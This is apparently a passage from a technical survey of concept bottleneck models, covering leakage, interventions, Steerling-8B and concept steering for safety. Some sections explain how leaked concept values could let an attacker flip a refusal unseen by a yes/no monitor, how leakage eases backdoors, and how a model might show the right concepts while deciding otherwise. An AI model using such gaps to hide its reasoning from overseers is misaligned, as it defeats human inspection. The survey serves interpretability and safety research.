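| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Extra concept loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task but not on the knee task. The model with an extra concept loss was the most accurate on the bird task, but changing its concept predictions by hand does not affect which species it predicts.

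The bottleneck models, which were trained on the concept labels, got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird attributes wrong, while linear probes fitted afterwards to a model trained without concepts got 9.3% wrong.

Koh and colleagues simulated correction by an expert by replacing the predicted concept values with the recorded true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best with all ten corrected, because its *f* had trained on true values. In a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, replacing the concept values with the true ones made the grades slightly worse, so the original values must have affected the grades in some way that their names did not describe.

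### How a correct concept can carry the answer

That extra work is *leakage*. In terms of *mutual information*, which measures how many bits of uncertainty about one thing another removes, a concept value leaks when

I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > I(*C*; *Y*).

The predicted concept *Ĉ* then contains more information about the output *Y* than the true concept *C* does.

Suppose an assistant has the concept "mentions another person", and every request in a dataset mentions one, so the true value *C* is always 1. Half the requests call for a refusal (*y* = 1) and half for an answer (*y* = 0). The model's predicted value *Ĉ* is 0.9 when *y* = 1 and 0.8 when *y* = 0. At a threshold of 0.5, these predictions are 100% accurate. Because *C* is constant, it contains no information about *y*, and I(*C*; *Y*) = 0. But *Ĉ* determines *y* completely, so with balanced labels I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) is 1 bit.

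Joint training can favor this arrangement. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give an average concept loss of (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.8)/2 = 0.16, whereas a constant output of 1 would give zero. But they can also let the task loss fall from 0.69, the loss for guessing, to nearly zero. The total loss is then lower whenever λ is below about 4.2, and Koh and colleagues used values of 1 and 0.01. A larger λ may only move the outputs closer together, since 0.999 and 0.99 carry the same bit with a concept loss of less than 0.006.

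The leak also means that correcting a value can make a prediction wrong. If *f* refuses whenever the value is above 0.85, it is right every time. But if a reviewer correctly changes a value from 0.8 to 1, *f* wrongly refuses a request it had handled correctly. Correcting the value for every request would cut the assistant's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Leakage can arise even when *g* never receives the final labels. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows this with four clusters of points, where knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. From bottom to top, the clusters lie at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is false for the lower two and true for the upper two, while the label alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. A concept predictor that applied σ to the height would output 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding these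 values gives the correct concept, but the unrounded values differ between clusters, so a second classifier can learn from them which clusters have label 1.

In the experiment, that second classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the raw concept values and 49.5% from the thresholded ones, about the same as guessing. In a similar dataset where the concept was false for every point, the figures were 98.1% and 47.4%. An earlier test by Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits and only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, and the model still classified digits as odd or even with about 69% accuracy.

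Thresholding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two labels, so uncertainty about the concept was a valid clue to the label. Thresholding cut accuracy there to 51.9%. They raised it to 95.2% by running the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, thresholding each result and averaging the votes. The same method correctly left accuracy on the first dataset at 49.7%.

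Thresholding does not always stop leakage completely. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues note in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that Mahinpei and colleagues also found a weaker form of leakage with thresholded values. Presumably the pattern of a model's mistakes can be informative. Independent training protects against this because *f* never sees those mistakes during its training.

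### Measuring leakage

Comparing I(*Ĉ*; *Y*) with I(*C*; *Y*) can miss a leak if the predicted concept has lost some of its proper information while gaining some that it should not have. Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate

I(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − H(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about *Y*. They train one classifier to predict *y* from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their losses is the leakage. In the example of the assistant it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

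They tested the measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could set the amount of leakage, and the estimates generally rose and fell with it. However, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for real information, and the results depended on the type of classifier. An estimate near zero is therefore weak evidence that nothing is leaking.

A single number also doesn't show where the leak is. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, first build a decision tree from true concepts. They then check whether the raw concept values can further divide the cases at each end point. If they can, the information gained by that split measures the leakage for that group of cases. A developer could use this to find which kinds of request an assistant decides using information other than the named concepts.

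Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score two kinds of leakage separately: leaked information about the task and leaked information about other concepts. They illustrate both scores with a task in which *y* is 1 if either of two concepts is true. With λ = 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept. Across models and datasets, the scores predicted how well models responded to correction better than earlier measures did. They trace leakage to weak concept supervision, missing concepts, concept representations with too much capacity, and a final classifier too simple for the task.

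These scores measure what a concept value contains, but *f* may not use all of it. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what *f* uses, without needing concept labels. The test rounds each concept value to 0 or 1, in effect "correcting" the model with its own answers. Rounding doesn't change the concepts a person would read off, so any large drop in accuracy must come from *f* relying on the unrounded values.

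Their models sorted pictures of robots into two invented types, based on body parts such as the shape of the head or feet. An ordinary bottleneck trained on concept labels from CLIP, an image-and-text model, was 71.9% accurate. Replacing its uncertain concept predictions with the true values cut accuracy to 53.6%. Using the models' own rounded predictions instead lowered accuracy about as much, so most of the loss came from destroying leaked information. Models trained on accurate labels gained more from the true values than from their own rounded predictions.

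Developers can also train models to reduce leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a leakage penalty to the loss and reports that task leakage fell by about 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145. Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty does not target it.

### When several meanings fit the same labels

A bottleneck's concepts may not match their names even if it has no leakage and all its predictions are correct. For example, suppose an assistant should refuse requests for dangerous instructions *or* someone's private data, but its developer has labelled only whether each request should be refused. The table shows three versions of the concept predictor, with the value for "dangerous" first and the value for "private" second.

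| True concepts | Intended version | Swapped version | Merged version | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | yes |

All three versions refuse exactly the right requests. There are 27 such versions, because each of the last three rows can take any of three pairs of values without affecting the refusals. Researchers call this an *identifiability* problem, because the labels do not determine which version the model learns, and they call the unintended versions *reasoning shortcuts*. The versions can behave differently once someone edits the rule. For example, if the developer changes it to allow requests for private data, the swapped version will start giving out dangerous instructions.

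Concept labels narrow the choice. Labelling the requests in the second row leaves nine versions, also labelling the third row leaves three, and adding the fourth leaves one. Because these labels are expensive, many developers now get them from models that process both images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three such designs with expert labels on three datasets. The models' labels could differ considerably from the experts'. In many cases the bottlenecks still made correct predictions from poor concepts, and overall, concept quality was not strongly related to prediction accuracy.

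Even a complete set of concept labels may not ensure that a network learns the intended concepts. For the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues gave every member of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. A network could therefore get all 112 attributes right by identifying the species from any features and predicting the attributes that go with it, without using the wing to determine the wing's colour. Some photographs labelled "striped breast" show the bird from behind, so a network can only match that label by using other features. Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that accurate concept predictors do not necessarily rely on the relevant part of the image.

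### Incomplete lists and the case for leakage

Developers seldom have a complete list of the concepts relevant to a task. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which is how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. The trained model may encode information about the spread in its value for the grade, in which case a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information.

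*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage rather than eliminate it, as is usually recommended, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts can't be accurate without it. In one experiment on the birds, an independent bottleneck with only 22 concepts identified 47.6% of species correctly. A model that also had 500 unlabelled units, which could carry any information useful to *f*, reached 73.3%.

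Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the unlabelled units contain everything relevant that the named concepts miss, and the information about each named concept stays in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage this, the training adds the task loss that the model would have if someone set every named concept to its true value. This favours models that use the named concepts for the information they provide and the unlabelled units for the rest.

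With a heavy weight on this term, the 73.3% model predicted its concepts about as well as the independent model and improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected them. Its final layer also used the concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the independent model. The average was 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts, and 2.0 for the same design without the extra term.

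Better predictions after correcting a unit are weak evidence that the unit represents its intended concept. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same term to a network with no concept loss and no bottleneck, by choosing 22 units and setting them to the true concept values in some of the training computations. Correcting those units by hand then improved the network's predictions, so it had learned to use the corrected values. Without correction, however, the units' values distinguished the presence of their concepts from their absence with an average AUROC of only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the proper bottlenecks.

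In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes. The correction changes the concept while the unlabelled units keep their old values, and *f* may handle the new combination badly. The original paper had partly acknowledged this, stating that benign leakage alone could not guarantee useful corrections without a suitable *f*.

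The reply's more practical point is that correcting only some of the concepts can make a right answer wrong. Suppose an assistant refuses requests to get into an account unless the owner has given permission. Someone with permission asks to get into an account, but the model misses both the request and the permission, so it answers, which happens to be right. If a reviewer corrects only the first concept, the assistant refuses, and it answers again only when the reviewer corrects the second. This can happen in a single case without any leakage. Verghese and colleagues study average harm over the data and find more of it when the concept list is less complete. Espinosa Zarlenga's training term reduced the harm from correcting every concept but did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. Adding a penalty for each step at which a further correction raises the loss made such harm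 much rarer and smaller.

For safety, the defence is right about accuracy, because a filter that could act only on listed harms would miss all the others. But a model with 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled units can classify a request as harmful and still answer it, for reasons that no one can read. Average accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how often an attacker could cause this. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate and does not try to rebut them, arguing that all neural networks share the problem. That is true, but developers who choose a bottleneck for safety usually hope it will have less of the problem than other networks. They could get some of the benefit at lower risk by letting the unlabelled units add refusals but never cancel one that the named concepts require.

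### Unfamiliar inputs and attacks

A bottleneck can help when a cue that was reliable in training becomes misleading in use. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The network without concepts misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottlenecks misidentified 48% to 50%. This is probably because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the background predicts it poorly. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

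The bottlenecks still got about half the birds wrong, although they got only about 7% of the attributes wrong. Small concept errors add up when a decision depends on many concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues show this with pictures of completed Sudoku grids, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. If a model independently misclassifies each one 1% of the time, it makes at least one mistake on 24% of grids. At 3%, it does so on 56%. The researchers saw a similar pattern in their models when they made the handwriting hard to read. Accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one error rose from a quarter to more than half. An assistant that answers only if a request passes a long list of checks would have the same weakness.

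A new feature that the concept list doesn't cover is a harder problem. In the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on four kinds of foot absent from training. The task depended on whether a foot was pointed or flat, but the concept list named only the six specific kinds seen in training. Even with every concept corrected, an ordinary bottleneck was 77% accurate on robots with new feet and 92% on the others. With "pointed or flat" as a concept, the figures were 91% and 93%.

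Three designs that let extra information past the named concepts could in principle have recovered the missing concept, but none of them beat a network without concepts. In one design, a probe trained on the new feet could read their shape from the internal values with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on the familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate. The internal values contained the information in a form that the rest of the model had not learned to use. This is evidence against relying on leakage to make up for an incomplete list of concepts, at least when the unlisted feature is also new.

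There is less evidence on deliberate attacks. Parisini and colleagues cite Lai and colleagues (2025), who show that leakage can make it easier to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's predictions. A leak could also help an attacker who has no access to training. With the assistant whose outputs were 0.9 and 0.8, the attacker would only need a wording that lowers the concept value by 0.1 to turn a refusal into an answer. The concept would still be correct, so a monitor that displays only "yes" or "no" would show nothing unusual. Without the leak, the attacker would have to make a concept visibly wrong.

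### Whether people make better decisions

The benefit of correction also depends on the reviewer, who helps little if they get the same concepts wrong as the model, even if they are accurate on average. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, each of which was right about the robots' concepts about 80% of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have, and the language model's only 11%. The expert's errors were spread evenly across concepts, while the language model did no better than chance on whether a robot had knees, the concept the bottleneck most often got wrong.

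*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with human participants. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received one of four levels of support.

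| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Prediction and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts helped compared with no support, but it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone in either study. The best groups did only slightly better than the model alone, at 80%. On the emails, the concepts helped most clearly when the model made errors, which human oversight is supposed to catch. In those cases, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction.

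Participants who could change the concepts mostly did so sensibly. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones, and they were more accurate on birds for which they had changed something (88% against 79%). With the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, but changing concepts made no difference to their accuracy. About a third of participants in each study never changed anything. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than with the prediction alone. This may be because the remaining participants were more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference with the emails.

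They conclude that bottlenecks help most when the task is hard for people and the concepts are easy to see. Both studies used only six concepts and two possible answers, so they don't show how people would cope with hundreds of concepts. Judging whether a request is harmful is also more like judging whether an email applies time pressure than seeing whether a bird has a striped chest, so the weaker email results are probably the better guide for someone reviewing an assistant's refusals.

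## Concept bottlenecks inside language models

A model that only identifies birds can work from 112 named attributes. A language model has to choose each token of its answer from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, and a fixed list of concepts can't hold enough information for that. If an assistant computed the score of every possible next token from a single concept, "harmful", it would give the same answer to a question about bread and a question about tax, because both have the value 0. A longer list would allow more varied answers, but it would also have to cover grammar, facts and whatever the assistant had written so far.

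The usual solution is to add unlabelled units for everything the list of concepts leaves out, like the 500 that Espinosa Zarlenga added to the bird model, and to compute the next token from both the labelled and unlabelled units. As in that model, the unlabelled units may also encode concepts already on the list, so the assistant's refusals could depend on them instead of on the unit named "harmful".

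### Keeping named concepts out of the second channel

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried to close this route in a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They placed two parallel layers between the model's activations and its output:

next-token scores = *W*₁*c* + *W*₂*u* + constant.

Here *c* holds the values of the named concepts, with negative values set to zero, and *u* holds the values of the unlabelled units. Fine-tuning combines the ordinary next-word loss with a loss on the concept labels.

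Sun and colleagues use a form of *adversarial training* to keep the named concepts out of *u*. They train a small linear classifier to predict the concept from *u*, and at the same time train *u* to make the classifier's predictions useless. The loss for *u* is the sum of *p* ln *p* over the concepts, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to each. With two concepts, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of −0.33 and an even split gives −0.69, so gradient descent pushes towards the even split. The classifier is not used after training.

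They tested the method on four text datasets, using each dataset's categories as the concepts. To steer the model, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check the category of the output.

| Text | Concepts | Detection, without adversarial training | Steering, without | Detection, with | Steering, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
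| Film reviews | 2 | 96.8% | 57% | 96.4% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3% | 69% | 98.6% | 95% |
| News | 4 | 94.2% | 52% | 94.4% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 99.3% | 21% | 99.2% | 76% |

Without adversarial training, the encyclopedia model recognised the category almost perfectly, but setting a category by hand usually failed to produce text in that category. A developer who checked only detection would have thought the bottleneck worked.

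The loss of fluency varied by dataset. Sun and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is higher when the original Llama 3 predicts the generated text less well. On Yelp reviews, the bottleneck model's perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and most of that gap was present without adversarial training. On film reviews, adversarial training roughly doubled the bottleneck model's perplexity, from 59 to 116, compared with 85 for the ordinary model. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

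A linear classifier is a sensible opponent because the output layer that takes *u* as input is also linear, but the classifier can miss information that the output layer can use. Suppose *u* has two units, each equally often 1 or −1, which are equal when a request is harmful and opposite when it is harmless. A linear classifier trained on these units can do no better than assign a probability of 0.5 to every request. The output layer, however, could give "Sorry" the score *u*₁ + *u*₂, "Unfortunately" −(*u*₁ + *u*₂), "Sure" *u*₁ − *u*₂, and "Certainly" *u*₂ − *u*₁. If these were the only four words, the model would open with a refusal on 79% of harmful requests and 21% of harmless ones without using the named concept.

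For a safety test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot with four named units. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the response benign or toxic. The chatbot detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy on the test set, and its responses followed the chosen setting 91% of the time. The detection result is weak evidence that the chatbot would catch jailbreaks, because harmfulness probes can become much less accurate on unfamiliar data. Detecting a harmful request also doesn't set the response units. A person or a rule has to do that, and anyone with access to the units can just as easily choose "toxic".

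All these models had between 2 and 14 concepts, and the data came with concept labels. For text classifiers with hundreds of concepts, Sun and colleagues had to generate the labels. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, and a second model scored how similar each text was to each concept. Sun and colleagues then set a text's score for a concept to zero if ChatGPT had proposed that concept for a different class. This raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on average, to the level of ordinary models. But a favourable restaurant review that complains about the bill now gets a zero for "overpriced". The concept labels contain information about the text's class, so a unit can match its label perfectly and still leak that information.

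### Steerling-8B and its concept library

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger model of this kind, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and learned with its concepts in place from the start of training. It is a *diffusion* language model, meaning that it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. Guide Labs (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the model splits its last hidden state *h* into three parts:

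*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

Each of the 33,732 known concepts has a name, a learned vector and a value between 0 and 1 for how active it is. The known part is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its value. The discovered part works the same way with 101,196 concepts that have no labels. The residual is whatever remains of *h*. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each token.

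A linear output layer then turns the three parts into token scores. Suppose *h* is (2, 1), and the output layer computes the score of "landlord" as 1.5 times the first number plus the second. A known concept, "tenancy law", contributes (1.8, 0) to *h*, and a discovered concept contributes (0, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.5). The score is

2.7 (known) + 0.5 (discovered) + 0.8 (residual) = 4.0.

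Setting "tenancy law" to zero while keeping the other parts fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.7. With a probe or a sparse autoencoder, a researcher would have to estimate this effect.

Training on named concepts at this scale requires labelling over a trillion tokens, far too many to do by hand. Guide Labs produced the labels with a pipeline called Atlas. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages. The pipeline grouped similar tags into clusters, dropped the incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting concepts to new text and labelled about 11 billion passages.

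Most of the library's concepts, about 33,606, are topics. Another 80 or so are tones, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only 8 are categories relevant to alignment. A developer can therefore find a concept for tenancy law more easily than one for deceiving the user.

Another language model rated the labels on held-out passages from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. Guide Labs counted a label as a success if it scored at least 2, which meant that the concept was minimally present. In a small study, human raters judged how well concept names fitted lists of typical words. The pipeline's names for 34 concepts scored 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The human study is good evidence that the names make sense, but not that the labels on billions of passages are right.

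The labels also don't specify where in a passage a concept occurs. The concept loss combines the values at all the tokens into a probability that the concept appears at least once. In a passage of 150 tokens, a value of 0.01 at every token gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. The model can therefore assign a high probability to a labeled concept without finding the words that justify the label.

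Three further measures keep each part to its intended role. One loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and another penalises linear correlation between the two groups. Training also switches off some of the residual at random, so that the model relies on it less. To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first often fed the correct concept labels to the output layer instead of the model's own predictions. It phased this out by the end of training because the model has no labels when it is in use. The last stage is therefore closer to joint training, which can encourage leakage.

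### The performance cost

Guide Labs trained small models with and without the concepts, using both left-to-right and diffusion designs, and concluded that the concepts add a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. The concept module's share of the parameters shrinks with scale, from about 89% in a design with 10 million parameters to 4% in Steerling-8B.

The fitted curves probably overstate how quickly models with concepts improve. They show these models improving faster than ordinary ones and eventually overtaking them, but Guide Labs offers a more plausible explanation: the huge library hurt the smallest models' performance, which made the later improvement look steep. The fits predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. But the small models used at most about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training, roughly 250 times fewer than Steerling-8B, so the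 fits are only indirect evidence of how much the concepts hurt performance at full size.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard benchmarks, about 10% below the 57.8 average of six open models of similar size that were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models' averages ranged from 48.2 for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. Steerling-8B beat Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B overall, but only because of school maths problems, on which it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. It was slightly behind both on the other six benchmarks combined.

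This gap doesn't measure the effect of the concepts alone, because the models also differ in their data and design. Steerling-8B also had problems unrelated to its concepts. Late in its main training run, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter below its peak because the training masked too much of the text. A further stage of training reversed the drop.

The residual may be one reason the concepts reduce performance so little. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had described a design without a residual, in which every prediction had to pass through known or discovered concepts. They said interpretability imposed a "fixed tax". But when Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models of roughly a billion parameters, removing the residual cut accuracy from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test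 of choosing sensible endings on which guessing scores 25%. The company kept the residual, although no one can interpret the information that passes through it.

Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that deleting the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible if the model needs the residual mainly during training. Many benchmarks also only require a model to rank a few given answers, so they could miss damage to longer text.

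### How much passes through the named concepts

Guide Labs' main measure of whether the model uses its concepts is *concept contribution*. For each predicted token, it adds the sizes of the known and discovered contributions, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total size of all three. Steerling-8B averages 0.876. Three very different predictions could all produce about that figure:

| Known | Discovered | Residual | Token's score | Concept contribution |
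|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

In the middle case, named concepts supply only 6% of the score. In the last case, the known and discovered contributions cancel out, and the whole score comes from the residual. The 0.876 therefore isn't the share of a prediction that comes from known concepts. By itself, it is compatible with almost any share up to 87.6%.

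Concept contribution can also be misleading because token probabilities depend only on the differences between token scores. If a concept adds 5 to the score of every token in the vocabulary, it raises concept contribution without changing any probability.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names the discovered concepts after training, based on the tokens each one favours. Examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts, though a language model rated the two groups similarly clear. The discovered concepts' names are as tentative as those of a sparse autoencoder's features, but the output layer uses the concepts directly.

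The known concepts do better on tests of their labels. The model detects them in new text with an AUROC of 0.962, though the test labels presumably come from Atlas and include any mistakes it makes. When a language model rated how well the tokens each concept favours fit its name, the average score was 3.77 out of 5. This result is more convincing because no loss in the main training run directly rewarded that fit, although later training did for some text.

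### Steering and suppressing concepts

Steerling-8B at first responded poorly to steering, even though a concept with its own term in the output should be easy to steer. Guide Labs tested 72 random concepts by adding each one's vector to the model's activations across a range of layers. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written.

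| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After main training, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Describing the concept in the prompt produced much better writing and nearly as much of the concept. The further training included four short phases that taught the model to respond to steering. These phases used about 400 million individually labeled tokens and rewarded the model for activating the injected concept and for using words typical of it. In a separate comparison, adding these phases raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24, but raised quality from 0.99 to 1.14. They seem mainly to have made steered text less clumsy.

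Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reports a larger test by Guide Labs, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality by 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. Both tests used mostly ordinary topics, so they don't show how well steering towards honesty or away from manipulation would work.

Suppressing a concept takes more than deleting its term from a sum. Each concept raises some token scores and lowers others, so subtracting it also raises the scores it had lowered. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely. To avoid this, Guide Labs lowers only the scores that the concept raises, and also pushes the model's earlier activations away from the concept. Part of this method is effectively a word filter, so a model could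 still express the same idea in other words. Nguyen illustrates suppression with a single prompt, about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

The main safety demonstration is Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). It used prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, on subjects including weapons, self-harm and manipulation. The unmodified model gave harmful responses to 80% of them. Controlling its concepts cut this to 29%, which Guide Labs says was better than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 corrective examples. The two methods were applied to different models, so the comparison can't show which works better on the same model. The post also doesn't report the number of prompts or any measure of fluency.

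The 29% figure covers two different methods. One suppresses the concepts that are active in a harmful response. The other records the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes it on the model when it receives a harmful prompt. The model then refuses, for example, to explain how to make an explosive from household materials. Imposing the pattern on a harmless prompt would presumably cause a refusal too, so this method needs a separate way to decide which prompts are harmful. The post doesn't report how often harmless requests would be refused. With these interventions, almost three in ten harmful prompts still succeeded, even though no attacker had adapted the prompts to the defence.

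All the measurements of Steerling-8B described here, including the scaling curves, interpretability scores, steering tests and safety results, come from Guide Labs. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an engineer from outside Guide Labs ran the released model and generated text without trouble, but did not evaluate it systematically. The package page on PyPI, a repository for Python software, lists an open licence, so other researchers can repeat most of the tests on the finished model. Repeating the scaling experiments would be much more expensive.

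### What the exact sum leaves open

On the forum LessWrong, the user simulus objected that Steerling-8B might only look interpretable. Training rewards the model when its units match the labels, so it could learn to display the right concepts while making its decisions some other way. The user called this training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it.

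The exact sum answers part of this objection well. Unlike a separate harmfulness output, each active concept in Steerling-8B is part of the calculation that produces the next token, so removing "tenancy law" lowers the score of "landlord" by 2.7.

But the three parts would add up to *h* even if the labels were meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. Suppose the vector for "tenancy law" contributed an arbitrary (−1, 3) instead of (1.8, 0). The residual would become (3, −2.5), the three contributions would be 1.5, 0.5 and 2.0, and the score would still be 4.0. Evidence that a label fits therefore has to come from somewhere else. Guide Labs acknowledges that leakage can also make a name incomplete while the sum stays exact, as when a unit called "sports" carries information about gender.

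The sum also covers only the last step of the calculation. In Steerling-8B, 32 layers process the text before the concept module receives *h*. The word "kill" in a question about a frozen program might cause those layers to steer the model toward a refusal. The module might then activate a concept for violence, which adds 3 to the score of "Sorry". This concept would have made "Sorry" more likely, but the model would have refused because of a misleading word. A developer could discover this by changing "kill" to "close" and running the model again, but not by inspecting the sum.

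Those earlier layers also pass information between positions in the text through attention, without using the concept module. Removing a concept's contribution at the output therefore doesn't remove the concept from the activations the model uses for other words. Guide Labs claims only that people can trace certain contributions to the model's output, not that they can understand the whole model.

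In Guide Labs' first steering test, injecting a concept's vector into the earlier layers failed to activate the matching unit for roughly a third of concepts, however strong the injection. The model had not learned to respond to these vectors as inputs, even though the output layer used them to compute token scores. Guide Labs associates this problem with rarer concepts.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Working with ordinary language models, Hewitt trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task individually but towards an unrelated task when added together. Nguyen describes steering in Steerling-8B as "concept algebra", in which a developer can add and remove concepts. The algebra is exact in the output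 layer, but the method also injects vectors into earlier layers, where doubling or combining them can have effects that the algebra doesn't predict.

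## Choosing what a model learns during fine-tuning

Guide Labs had to train Steerling-8B from scratch to build in its named concepts. Most developers instead fine-tune an existing model on examples, and the model often learns several things from them at once. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay from a company that studies the internals of neural networks, gives the example of worked mathematics problems written in pirate speech. A model trained on them gets better at mathematics but also learns to talk like a pirate all the time.

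The developer could rewrite every example in plain English. Or they could leave the examples unchanged and train the model end to end as usual, but use a direction or a label for the unwanted concept to keep that concept out of the model's weights.

Goodfire first lists what a training example would teach the model. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and takes its dot product with each sparse autoencoder feature, weighted by how active the feature is. For the pirate text, the list includes encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with pirates or mathematics. Under the company's proposal, *intentional design*, a person could ask for less pirate speech and software would block the matching changes. A language model following written principles could also make these choices for every example.

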